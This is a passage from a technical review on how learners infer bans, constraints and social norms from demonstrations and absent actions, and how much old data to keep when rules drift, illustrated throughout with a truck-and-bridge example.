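The answer is incomplete. The algorithm needs a long enough sample, but the required length is unknown, so the learner can't tell when it has seen enough. And because the algorithm learns a distribution, it can distinguish a ban from a lack of interest only for actions that people would sometimes take.

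More detailed observations can help. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, asks separately whether the language permits a form, whether the occasion called for its meaning, and whether the speaker chose it over the alternatives. In the bridge example, the use rate q is the share of trucks that need to cross the river multiplied by the share of those that would choose the bridge if it were open. A rate of 0.1 could mean that 12.5% of trucks need to cross and 80% of those would take the bridge.

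Even when a learner knows that the bridge is open, counting crossings only lets it estimate the product of two shares, the share of trips that have to cross the river and the share of those that use the bridge. A learner that also records destinations can estimate each share separately, and it learns more from each relevant trip. If a truck has to cross the river and takes the tunnel instead, the odds of a ban rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, assuming that trucks never violate a ban. Four such trips raise the probability of a ban from 10% to above 95%. Trips that stay on one side of the river don't change it.

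Absences are also stronger evidence of a ban when they come from many sources rather than one. Zhao calculates the chance that a permitted form with an average use rate of 20% is missing on 16 occasions in a row. If the occasions come from 16 independent contexts, the chance is 2.8%. If they all come from one context with its own unknown rate, it is 23%, because people may rarely use the form in that context. Sixteen hauliers who avoid the bridge are therefore better evidence of a ban than one haulier who avoids it 16 times.

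Related actions help a learner estimate how often an action would occur if it were allowed. In another of Zhao's calculations, the learner starts out 80% sure that a form is permitted and then fails to hear it 16 times, four times in each of four contexts. It remains 70% sure if it had earlier heard related forms on none of 12 occasions, but only 4% sure if it had heard them on 6 of the 12. Similarly, the absence of trucks on a bridge suggests a ban more strongly if trucks regularly use the city's other bridges.

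An action that at first seemed likely to be permitted can later seem more likely to be banned than one that at first seemed doubtful. Suppose the learner is 90% sure that one form is permitted and, if it is, expects to hear it on 30% of occasions. It is 60% sure that a second form is permitted and, if it is, expects to hear it on 4% of occasions. After six occasions with neither form, the learner is 51% sure that the first is permitted and 54% sure that the second is.

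These are calculations, and Zhao proposes new experiments to test them. The data in the paper support some of the assumptions behind them:

- Five experiments by Samara and colleagues taught invented languages to adults and children. Learners restricted a missing combination more when the form they heard instead had the same meaning than when it meant something else. The difference was 0.85 rating points.
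- Among 399 of these learners, ratings of the missing combinations slightly improved predictions of whether they would produce them. The gain was 0.036 nats per production, or about 4% more probability on the choice the learner actually made. It was close to zero in the first two experiments.
- In recordings of 11 families, the use of "a" and "the" varied between families more than the words and grammar could explain. Adults used no article at all in 195 of 805 combinations of family, noun and grammatical role, against about 170 expected if every family had the same rates. Long gaps can therefore arise locally without any ban.
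- Children's judgments of 60 verbs in each of five languages were less informative. A model that combined verb meaning with competition between forms beat a simpler combination of cues most clearly in Japanese and K'iche', but in both languages a model that used only the type of construction did slightly better still.

### Do language models use absence in the same way?

Samara and colleagues' result fits a theory linguists call *statistical preemption*, which holds that hearing one form where another would have worked is evidence against the other. For example, hearing "She made the baby laugh" is evidence against "She laughed the baby". Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, report that language models learn this way too. They measured how much more surprising a model finds the unusual form of a sentence than the usual one. For one 7-billion-parameter model,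 this gap correlated with human preferences at r = 0.79 across 80 verbs. The gap was also larger for verbs with one dominant competing form than for equally frequent verbs without one.

Wang and colleagues object that the gap can widen without any change in how the model treats the unusual form, because more examples of the usual form make that form less surprising. They measured surprise at the unusual form alone, in small models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed from the training data either the sentences like "made the baby laugh" or the same number of other sentences with that verb.

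Removing the competing form generally made "Tommy laughed Mary" less likely, when it should have made the sentence more likely if that form counted as evidence against it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn from verbs such as "boil", which appear in both patterns, that the patterns go together. They found a weak effect in the expected direction only when they removed the competing form for all verbs at once. Their experiments cover one construction and one small model design, so larger models may behave differently. But they show that a learner can treat the use of one form as evidence that the other is allowed, as if it saw trucks using the tunnel and concluded that they may use the bridge as well.

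## How do learning algorithms infer constraints from demonstrations?

To treat absence as evidence, a learner needs to know the use rate q. Most algorithms that infer constraints get it from a model of what the demonstrator wants. If the bridge is the fastest way across the river, a driver who wants to cross as quickly as possible will almost certainly take it when it is open, so even one trip through the tunnel is strong evidence that the bridge is banned.

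Suppose a crossing takes 10 minutes by the bridge, 14 by the tunnel, 20 by the ring road and 35 by the ferry. A driver who takes the tunnel has passed up a route that is 4 minutes faster, which a ban on the bridge would explain. The choice gives no evidence of whether the ring road or the ferry is banned, because both are slower than the tunnel and the driver had no reason to take either.

### From cheaper routes to forbidden places

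Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this inference into an algorithm for robots. The learner must already know what cost the demonstrator is minimising, how the robot can move, and where each task starts and ends. It then works as follows:

1. Take a demonstration and generate other trajectories that complete the same task at a lower cost. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, moves a random distance in a random direction while staying among the cheaper trajectories, and repeats.
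2. Label all of these trajectories unsafe. If the demonstration was the cheapest legal way to do the task, anything cheaper must break a rule that the learner doesn't know.
3. Divide the space into cells, and let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The values of O(z) must add up to 0 along every demonstration and to at least 1 along every unsafe trajectory.
4. Use an integer program to find values that meet all these conditions. To find out which cells are certainly forbidden, mark each cell as permitted in turn and check whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell must be forbidden.

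An unsafe trajectory shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden. For example, if a shorter route passes through 20 unfamiliar streets, any of them could be the closed one. Chou and colleagues therefore vary only a short stretch of the demonstration. If the resulting shorter route contains just one unfamiliar street, that street must be closed.

One experiment tested the value of the unsafe trajectories on a 5-by-5 grid, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the cells the demonstrators had visited. Only 3 were also consistent with the more efficient paths they had passed up. Those three sets differ on two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No task has a more efficient path through just one of the two, so more demonstrations of this kind can't show which of the three sets is correct.

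Such a learner is also limited in what it can know for certain. Suppose the city closes a whole district to trucks, and a truck moves one block at a time. To prove that a particular block is closed, the learner needs a better route than the one the driver took, on which every other block is known to be open. The blocks just before and after it are then open, so it must be at the edge of the district. Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can be certain only of this outer shell, which is one step deep. For continuous movement, the shell shrinks to the boundary itself.

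Having no proof that the inner streets are closed does little harm while the boundary stays where it is, since a truck can't reach the middle of the district without crossing the edge. But if the city reopens the outer streets, the learner can't tell whether the inner ones are still closed. It can infer that they are by assuming that forbidden areas are solid, and Chou and colleagues use a preference for smooth shapes in some experiments, but then the result is no longer guaranteed.

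A learner can generalize beyond its demonstrations if it knows which property the rule depends on. In one experiment, where a robot had to avoid steep ground, the learner recovered the exact slope limit from a single demonstration, and that limit then applied to every hillside on the map. Similarly, a learner that knows a bridge rule concerns weight can apply a limit learned from one trip to trucks it has never seen.

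The algorithm also has to allow for demonstrators who don't find the best route. If a demonstration's cost c may exceed the lowest legal cost by up to a fraction δ, only trajectories with a cost below c/(1 + δ) are certainly unsafe. If drivers are never more than 10% slower than necessary, a 14-minute trip through the tunnel rules out any legal route under 12.7 minutes, so the 10-minute bridge must be closed. If drivers may be 50% slower than necessary, the threshold drops to 9.3 minutes and the bridge could be open.

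### Choosing the most likely constraint

Another way to allow for imperfect choices is to treat them as partly random. Scobee and Sastry did this in 2020 with a *maximum-entropy* model, in which demonstrators usually, but not always, choose the trajectories with higher rewards. Most later methods use the same framework, according to Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In its simplest form, the probability of a trajectory τ is

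P(τ) = I(τ) · exp(r(τ)) / Z.

Here r(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and I(τ) is 1 if the constraint permits every step and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of I(τ) · exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Banning a trajectory that nobody took makes Z smaller, so every demonstrated trajectory becomes more probable. The learner looks for the bans that most increase the probability of the demonstrations.

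In the bridge example, suppose a route's probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each extra 4 minutes it takes. If all four routes are open, 69% of drivers take the bridge and 25% take the tunnel. If the bridge is closed, 81% take the tunnel. Each trip by another route is therefore 3.2 times as probable if the bridge is closed as if it is open, and five such trips raise the probability of a ban from 10% to above 95%. With a use rate of 0.1, the same increase took 50 trips.

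If no recorded trip used the ferry, banning it as well makes each of those trips about 0.4% more probable. A learner that only maximised likelihood would therefore ban every option absent from the record. To avoid this, these methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* that finding the best combination is intractable, although a greedy search can approximate it. A greedy learner would ban the bridge and then stop, because banning the ferry too would increase the likelihood so little.

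*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* learns constraints by alternating between planning and inference. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must find the shortest path across a grid. The agent starts with no known constraints, so it plans the direct path. The expert never goes that way, so the agent marks the region as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until its path matches the expert's. For a commute across the river, the agent would first plan to take the bridge, find that no truck driver does so, mark the bridge as forbidden and switch to the tunnel.

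This learner never tests whether the ferry is permitted, because it never plans to take it. If the tunnel and the ring road later flood, it will take the ferry without any evidence that trucks are allowed on it. This is the superset problem again, because knowing the demonstrator's goal helps the learner infer bans on actions that would have served that goal better than the demonstrated ones, but not on actions that only later become the best option.

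In 2021, Malik and co-authors extended the method to continuous situations and actions, where a learner can't go through possible bans one at a time. The learner can instead train a function φ(s, a) that estimates the probability that action a is safe in situation s, and multiply the values of φ along a trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out two weaknesses of this approach. First, small risks compound, so a trajectory of 100 steps that are each 99% safe scores only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which can make the learner too cautious. Second, a large reward can outweigh a serious risk. In the maximum-entropy model, a step with φ = 0.5 halves the weight of a trajectory, but an extra reward of 0.7 makes up for it, since exp(0.7) is about 2.

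### Is it a ban or a low reward?

All of these methods require a known reward, because a low reward can look like a ban. Drivers might avoid the bridge because it is closed, because it charges a toll or because its surface damages their tyres. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations, so most algorithms assume that the learner can observe the reward. A learner whose cost function leaves out the toll will mistake it for a ban.

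Demonstrations of several tasks help distinguish a constraint from a penalty when the tasks involve different rewards. Suppose the bridge has a 5-euro toll. If a gravel truck's time is worth 1 euro a minute, the 4 minutes saved by the bridge are worth 4 euros, so the driver takes the tunnel even if the bridge is open. For a truck carrying urgent medicines, a minute might be worth 5 euros, which makes the shortcut worth 20 euros. If that truck also takes the tunnel, a 5-euro toll can't be the reason. No number of tasks can rule out an even larger penalty, but each more urgent trip through the tunnel makes a penalty less plausible.

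Chou and colleagues make a similar argument for learning constraints that hold across tasks. A learner that treats a constraint as a penalty can't distinguish avoiding the penalty from pursuing that task's goal, so the penalty is hard to apply to a task with a different goal. More tasks also give the learner more starting points and destinations, so it can test more of the constraint's boundary.

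Some researchers have asked whether algorithms need to learn constraints separately from rewards. To imitate an expert, a learner could instead find a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Hugessen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this simpler method worked at least as well as learning a separate constraint. Yue and colleagues compared the two methods in theory and in new environments.

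A learner that models the constraint separately has to solve three nested problems: finding the best behaviour for a given penalty, adjusting the size of the penalty until that behaviour respects the constraint, and adjusting the constraint until the behaviour matches the expert's. A simpler method merges the constraint and the penalty into one correction term, so it has one fewer thing to optimise.

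Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on how many samples each method needs. The bound for learning a separate constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the learner gives to a reward one step later. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 100. Upper bounds don't prove that the separate constraint needs more data, but the separate constraint also took longer to learn in the experiments.

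The learner uses the extra data to work out which avoided actions would have earned more reward than the expert's actions. If an avoided action would have earned more, the constraint must forbid it. If it would have earned the same or less, no ban is needed to explain why the expert avoided it. A correction to the reward doesn't preserve this distinction, because it only has to make the expert's choice look best in the original environment. A change in rewards can therefore cancel out the correction, as in the earlier example of the two paths.

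Yue and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They trained both kinds of learner in four small grid worlds where reaching the goal earned 1, then moved the learners to versions where the goal earned between 2 and 15 and random movements were twice as frequent. The learners with reward corrections entered forbidden cells, while those with separate constraints came to avoid these cells and still earned about as much as the expert.

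The safety guarantee covers only hard bans on actions that are forbidden in both the old environment and the new one. If the city reopens the bridge and closes the tunnel, no action is forbidden in both, so a learned ban on the bridge would not keep the learner out of the tunnel. A separate theorem, about how well the learner performs in the new environment, assumes that the constraint is exactly the same in both.

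### Learning from fines and from obedience

People also follow many unwritten rules, and researchers in multi-agent systems have studied how a newcomer could learn these *social norms*. Some methods infer the norms from sanctions, such as a fine or a rebuke, and others from what people do when they are following the rules.

A sanction is close to a labelled negative example, but it requires someone to break the rule and someone else to react. If one truck trip in 1,000 crosses a closed bridge and the police fine one in ten of those drivers, an observer will see about one fine in every 10,000 trips. The rarity of crossings will usually have revealed the ban long before then. A fine is stronger evidence, though, because drivers might avoid the bridge for reasons other than a ban.

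*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a method by Oren and Meneguzzi that doesn't need sanctions. The learner works out what plan people are following and looks for actions that would fit the plan but that they avoid. It counts apparent violations of a norm and accepts the norm only if the count stays below a threshold. This is similar to the reasoning about better routes, but uses a library of plans instead of a cost function.

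*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) combines both kinds of evidence. Its model assumes that each person has their own desires but a norm applies to everyone in the same setting, so avoidance by many hauliers is stronger evidence of a ban than avoidance by one. A violation is evidence against the norm's existence, but a rebuke after the violation is evidence for it.

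To see whether people reason this way, Tan and Ong showed 200 American adults short stories about someone leaving a tray in a restaurant or dropping litter. Participants thought a norm was more likely to exist after seeing someone comply with it or enforce it, and less likely after seeing a violation or a bystander who said nothing. When a rebuke followed a violation, their belief in the norm recovered.

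In the littering story, the model in which norms affect both desires and actions matched people's judgments best (r = 0.93). A model with desires alone did worse (r = 0.77). In the tray story, both models scored 0.94, but two simpler models that included a norm did better, at 0.97 and 0.98. In both stories, participants thought a norm would affect what people did even if their desires stayed the same. But they judged a single imagined event, so the study doesn't show how well people learn a norm from many observations.

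### Sixty-eight possible norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested a similar idea on artificial agents. The agents collect apples in a simulated world, where the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Agents have roles such as farmer and cleaner. Three experienced agents follow five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and has to work out which of 68 possible norms are in force.

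For each possible norm, the newcomer calculates what the others would probably do if they pursued their own rewards while following that norm. It compares this with what they actually do and updates the probability of the norm by Bayes' rule. Once the probability reaches 95%, it counts the norm as learned. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers each norm as if it were the only one.

Over 13 runs, the newcomer learned most of the real norms but also many false ones. *Recall* is the share of real norms it learned, and *precision* is the share of learned norms that were real.

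| Share of the 300 steps completed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the newcomer had learned roughly four of the five real norms, along with about nine false ones. Watching for longer improved recall but lowered precision. When only one norm was in force, precision fell to 0.06, which again works out at about nine false norms. Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that learners without a model of the world have needed to learn norms from sanctions. But a newcomer that adopts rules this readily would give up many things it is allowed to do.

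Some of the false norms came from situations that never arose, such as the newcomer's conclusion that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody had a chance to move or stand still in those conditions. A learner that counted only missed opportunities would have found no evidence for this ban, just as trips that stay on one side of the river provide no evidence about the bridge.

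Other extra norms came from considering each norm separately. A rule that applies when the river is more than 30% dirty also covers every case where it is more than 40% dirty, so evidence for one often supports the other. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could see that one of the two explains the behaviour and the other adds nothing. Some of the extra norms were redundant rather than wrong, so the precision figure somewhat understates how well the newcomer did.

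The newcomer also missed a real norm, which was that farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the map to pay, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4, because it mistook a rule that was hard to follow for the absence of a rule. A learner can miss a ban in the same way if people often break it by accident, for example because the sign at the bridge is hard to see.

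In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan replaced agents when their lifespans ended with newcomers who had to learn the norms from the rest. A ban on overharvesting apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations didn't reliably survive with lifespans of 600 steps. One reason is that everyone followed the ban, while newcomers could learn an obligation for cleaners only by watching the one or two agents in that role.

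The design of the agents may explain part of the difference. Every 10 steps, they chose again which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned a long task, such as cleaning the river, halfway through. This gave the next generation less to learn from. The interruptions affected prohibitions less, because a prohibition only requires an agent to refrain from something.

Norms also emerged in groups that started with none. Agents tried out possible norms, others took this behaviour as evidence that the norms were real, and the group eventually agreed on a set, many of which served no purpose. Each agent assumed that the others knew the rules, even though the others were guessing too. Similarly, hauliers could keep following a bridge ban after its repeal if each avoids the bridge because the others do.

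### What if the rule changes during the demonstrations?

These methods generally assume that the same constraint applied throughout the demonstrations. If it changed, the old examples can bias the inferred constraint as well as add noise.

In Chou and colleagues' integer program, one legal crossing before the closure fixes O(z) at 0, or safe, for the bridge. A later trip through the tunnel implies the opposite, that the bridge is forbidden. When a demonstration contradicts an unsafe trajectory, the algorithm discards the unsafe trajectory. This rule is meant for conflicts caused by sampling errors, where it makes sense. After a closure, however, it makes the learner discard the new evidence and keep the old.

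The maximum-entropy model has the same problem when bans are absolute. A crossing has a probability of 0 if the bridge is closed, so a single old crossing rules out a ban for good. Allowing for violations reduces the problem, but a learner that gives every trip equal weight still adapts very slowly. Suppose the data include 900 trips with 90 crossings from when the bridge was open. With q = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and a prior probability of 10% for a ban, the learner will need about 3,200 more trips, all without a crossing, before the probability of a ban reaches 50%. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer also updates on everything it has seen, although the norms in that experiment stayed the same.

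Researchers who study social norms have given more attention to change. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis reviews 15 years of methods for identifying norms, including whether they can detect prohibitions without enforcement and adapt to drifting norms without starting again. Most offer some way to detect prohibitions, and about half are described as adapting. For example, some keep updating the probability of each norm, and others remove norms that no longer seem to apply.

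These answers record what each method is meant to do, not how well it performs on a common test. Several methods detect prohibitions by reading contracts, laws or messages, so they don't need to infer them from behaviour. Alcaraz notes that prohibitions remain hard to identify from observation when everyone complies.

Another approach lets the inferred rule or reward change over time but assumes that it rarely does. Without that assumption, a learner could explain any set of trips by treating the bridge as open during every crossing and closed during every other trip. Suppose instead that after the 900 trips, the learner puts the odds that the bridge has just closed at 1 to 1,000. It then needs only 67 trips without a crossing, rather than 3,200, to consider the bridge more likely closed than open.

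A learner can still confuse bans with rewards, because what people want can change too. If hauliers' customers across the river move away, the hauliers will stop crossing, just as they would after a closure, and a learner that doesn't record destinations can't distinguish the two cases.

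## How much old data should a learner keep when the rule may have changed?

Suppose trucks make 1,000 trips while the bridge is open, and 100 of those trips cross it. The city then closes the bridge, and none of the next 200 trips cross it. A learner that pools all 1,200 trips finds that 8.3% of them used the bridge, which is close to the 10% it expects from an open bridge. The last 200 trips alone are strong evidence that the bridge is closed, because if it were open, the chance of seeing no crossings in 200 trips would be less than one in a billion.

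This *pooling error* shrinks slowly. The average falls below 1% only after 9,000 trips without a crossing. If the learner assumes that nobody breaks the rule, the error never shrinks.

Keeping too little data is also a mistake. When a bridge is open, a learner that looks only at the last 20 trips will still see no crossings 12% of the time.

### The window trade-off

The simplest remedy is a *sliding window*, in which the learner uses only the m most recent examples. The best m is easiest to work out when the examples are labelled, and it depends on how flexible the possible rules are and how fast the rule changes.

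The *VC dimension* d of a class of rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. For weight limits on one bridge, d is 1, because a limit can permit or forbid any single truck, but no limit permits a heavy truck and forbids a lighter one. For a city with ten bridges, each with its own limit, d is 10.

The *drift rate* Δ is the share of cases whose verdict changes from one example to the next. If the rule stayed fixed, a learner with m correct labels would have an error of roughly d/m. But the oldest label in the window is m steps old, so the rule behind it may disagree with the current one on a share mΔ of cases. Adding the two gives

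error ≈ d/m + mΔ,

which is smallest at m = √(d/Δ), where it equals 2√(dΔ).

With ten bridges and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is 1,000 examples. The error is then about 2%, with 1% from having too few examples and 1% from outdated labels. A window of 100 gives an error of about 10%, nearly all of it from having too few examples. A window of 10,000 gives about the same error, but nearly all of it comes from outdated labels.

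This heuristic leaves out constants and logarithms, and it treats every example as if it were as old as the oldest one. It also counts wrongly permitting something and wrongly forbidding it as equal mistakes, although they matter differently for a constraint. Outdated labels lead the learner to permit trucks that are now too heavy if the city keeps lowering its weight limits, but they only make the learner too strict if the city keeps raising them.

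When a learner works from demonstrations, the window also has to be long enough for the absence of an action to be good evidence of a ban. Suppose only 1 truck in 100 would use a bridge when it is open. The learner that needed about 570 trips to become 95% sure of a ban can never become more than 22% sure with a window of 100 trips, however long the ban lasts.

### Guarantees for a known drift rate

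Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, summarise the theorems behind this trade-off. The best-known guarantee comes from work that Helmbold and Long published in 1994, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The cases are independent draws from a distribution that never changes.
- Every label is correct under the rule in force at the time, and that rule belongs to a class with VC dimension d.
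- The rule changes its verdict on at most a share Δ of cases at each step, and the learner knows Δ.

If the learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a window of suitable length, its error is at most a constant times √(dΔ log(1/Δ)). Long later removed the logarithm with a different method, which also allows the distribution of cases to change gradually.

Helmbold and Long also proved a lower bound on the error. Their example is equivalent to a city with n bridges, each with its own weight limit, where every bridge and every weight is equally common. Whatever method the learner uses, the limits can change in a way that pushes its error above √(nΔ)/e². For ten bridges and Δ = 0.00001, that is about 0.14%, much lower than the heuristic's 2%. The theory therefore gives the rate at which the error grows with d and Δ, but not its exact size. The same lower bound applies to rules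 that separate permitted from forbidden cases with a straight boundary.

Real labels contain mistakes, for example when a clerk misreads a truck's weight. In 1992 Bartlett introduced the assumption that the joint distribution of cases and labels moves by at most a known amount Δ at each step. Later work used this assumption without requiring any rule in the class to fit the labels perfectly. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) explain in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that the trade-off then becomes √(d/m) + mΔ, because averaging out noise takes more examples. The error beyond that of the best rule in the class can be reduced to order (dΔ)^(1/3), and they credit Barve and Long with showing that no better rate is possible under these assumptions.

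In the ten-bridge example, noisy labels lengthen the best window from 1,000 to about 2,900 and raise the error from 2% to about 9%. These figures are for the worst case, where label mistakes can follow any pattern. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a milder kind of noise, which flips each label independently with a probability that stays below one half. They prove that the error then returns to about √(dΔ), apart from logarithms and a factor that grows as that probability approaches one half.

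However, the method that achieves this may have to search an enormous number of rules. For straight boundaries with a gap between permitted and forbidden cases, Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose error grows as Δ^(1/3). They also show that a broad family of fast algorithms can't do better if a standard conjecture about computational difficulty is true. At Δ = 0.00001, Δ^(1/3) is about seven times as large as √Δ, so the lack of a fast algorithm could matter as much as the lack of data.

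If the drift rate stays constant, the learner keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the share of mistakes can fall towards zero if the average drift per step does too, as when a city revises its limits less and less often. For straight boundaries in the plane, they show this condition is also necessary. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) derives a related bound for performance measured as the data arrive. The bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√T over T steps and another that depends on how far the distribution moves per step on average.

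### When the drift rate is unknown

A learner rarely knows how fast a rule will change. Hanneke and colleagues choose the window from the data instead:

1. For each window length, look for a rule that makes few mistakes on that window and on every shorter one. The number allowed grows with d and with the logarithm of the window's length.
2. Keep the longest window for which such a rule exists.
3. Predict with the rule that stays furthest below the allowed number of mistakes across all these windows.

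This works because the current rule makes few mistakes on the ideal window. In the ten-bridge example, at most about 1% of the last 1,000 labels are out of date, so the current rule contradicts at most about 10 of them. The learner therefore keeps at least those 1,000 examples. The rule it finds also makes few mistakes on them, so that rule must agree with the current one on nearly all cases. Its error is about as low as if the learner had known the drift rate.

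The method relies on correct labels. If clerks get 5% of labels wrong, even a rule that never changes will contradict about 50 of the last 1,000, and the learner may shorten its window for no reason. Mazzetto and Upfal allow for noise by comparing windows with each other:

1. Start with a window of r = 1, the most recent example.
2. Compare the newest r examples with the newest 2r. For every rule in the class, calculate the difference between its error rates on the two sets, and take the largest difference.
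3. If this difference could be due to chance, double r and repeat. The cutoff shrinks roughly as 1/√r.
4. Otherwise stop, and learn from the newest r examples.

The learner only checks whether a longer window still looks like the current one. It doesn't estimate Δ, which would often be impossible with only one example from each moment. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing term. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In a follow-up, Mazzetto's *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), the learner also estimates the sampling error from the data, which can give a tighter bound.

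Comparing windows helps most when a rule moves back and forth. Suppose a weight limit keeps shifting between 20 and 20.1 tonnes. A learner given only the size of each shift has to allow for the possibility that the shifts could add up, so it discards old examples that are still almost entirely correct. The adaptive learner finds that the old examples agree with the new ones, so it keeps the old ones.

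Both guarantees involve large constants. With the constant in Hanneke and colleagues' proof, the learner wouldn't shorten its window until the best available rule had made at least 290 mistakes. Mazzetto and Upfal's cutoff is also very high. If crossings fall from 10% to zero, the averages for the newest r and 2r trips can differ by at most 5 percentage points. With standard constants and a 10% chance of failure, the cutoff for estimating a single crossing rate stays above 5 points until r reaches about 100,000, so the learner would keep pooling in the example of 1,200 trips. A practical version needs a more sensitive test, and the proofs don't cover every such test.

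### Sudden changes and returning rules

A fixed limit on drift per step suits a rule that changes gradually. When a city closes a bridge overnight, the drift is zero on almost every trip and large on one. The best window then contains every trip since the closure and none from before it. A fixed window of 1,000 trips would include outdated ones for the next 1,000 trips, then start discarding ones that are still useful. One alternative is to discard all earlier data whenever an alarm signals a change.

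Starting afresh wastes data when an old rule comes back. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) points out that a learner in this situation has to adapt to the current rule and also retain what it learned about earlier ones. For example, suppose the city closes the bridge for repairs and then reopens it. Every tenth trip crosses when the bridge is open, and none does during the closure, which lasts 200 trips. Four learners estimate the share of trips that use the bridge:

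- One pools every trip.
- One uses the last 100 trips.
- One uses decaying weights, so that each trip counts 1% less than the one after it.
- One has stored a model of the open bridge, with a crossing rate of 10%, and a model of the closed bridge, with a rate of 0.1%. It uses whichever fits the last 50 trips better.

| Learner | 50 trips after closure | 200 trips after closure | 20 trips after reopening | 200 trips after reopening |
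|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Last 100 trips | 5.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Decaying weights | 6.3% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Stored models | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Decaying weights behave much like a window, except that old trips lose influence gradually instead of dropping out all at once. Stored models adapt fastest because the learner only has to choose between two known rates. But real crossings are not evenly spaced, so about 3% of the time, 50 trips on an open bridge include fewer than two crossings and the learner wrongly chooses the closed model. It also has no suitable model for a rule it has never seen, such as a ban on heavy trucks only.

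### How much is an old model worth?

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, measure the benefit of reusing old data when the average being estimated jumps between M values and changes S times in T observations. If a learner starts over after each change, its total estimation error grows as √(ST). If it could correctly pool all the data from each value, the error would grow as √(MT). With 10,000 observations and 50 changes between two values, perfect reuse cuts the error to about a fifth.

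In practice, the learner has to infer which old data belong with the current value, and it detects each change late. Suppose the bridge is open for 200 trips at a time, and the learner needs 50 trips to detect each closure. It then records 50 trips from the closure as "open", so its estimated crossing rate for the open bridge is 20 in 250 trips, or 8%, instead of the true 10%. Collecting more data in this way won't correct the error.

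Gafni and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts a new block of data whenever it detects a change. It reuses an old block only if that block's average is close enough to the current one's, and it limits how much any block can influence later estimates. Newer blocks gradually replace those that reach the limit. If there are no more than about √T changes, the algorithm achieves the same growth rate as perfect reuse, up to logarithmic factors. Gafni and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this rate if changes are much more frequent, because the loss from detecting them dominates.

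Gafni and colleagues also tested the method on recordings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of a chemical. It did better than decaying weights, starting over, and an existing method that combines stored models. The sensor readings were real, but they had shuffled the order of the conditions and the length of each block, so the test doesn't show how often old conditions return in practice.

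Other methods differ in how they recognise a returning rule. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) describes a learner that stores a summary of each period so it can reuse the old classifier when a similar period occurs. The summary uses both labels and inputs because inputs alone may not reveal a rule change.

Storing examples of an old rule may not be worthwhile if the learner can quickly relearn it, even if the learner would recognise the rule perfectly when it returned. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a pretrained model that uses labelled table rows in its input to predict labels for new rows, without further training. When an old rule returned, a model that saw only the latest 1,000 rows was right 17% to 51% of the time over the next 500 rows. With stored rows from the old rule, its accuracy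 was at least 99%. But it reached 81% to 88% without stored rows when its input was cleared after a detected change and it learned the rule again.

Storage helped more when the rule was harder to learn. In artificial data, the model learned some rules from 50 rows but needed more than 1,000 for others. Wu and colleagues' method of storing old rows improved accuracy over starting afresh by up to 8.5 percentage points when relearning was slow, but by only 0.1 points on standard test data with easier rules. A stored model helps little with a simple closure, which is easy to relearn, but would help more in a city with many rules about weight, cargo and time of day.

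Storing old examples can be worse than starting afresh if it mixes examples from different rules. In tests by Wu and colleagues, storing old rows improved accuracy by 3.1 points when the blocks of data matched the rule changes, but lowered it by 3.7 points when the changes came 200 rows into each 500-row block. In other tests, their method for automatically finding the changes recovered most of the benefit.

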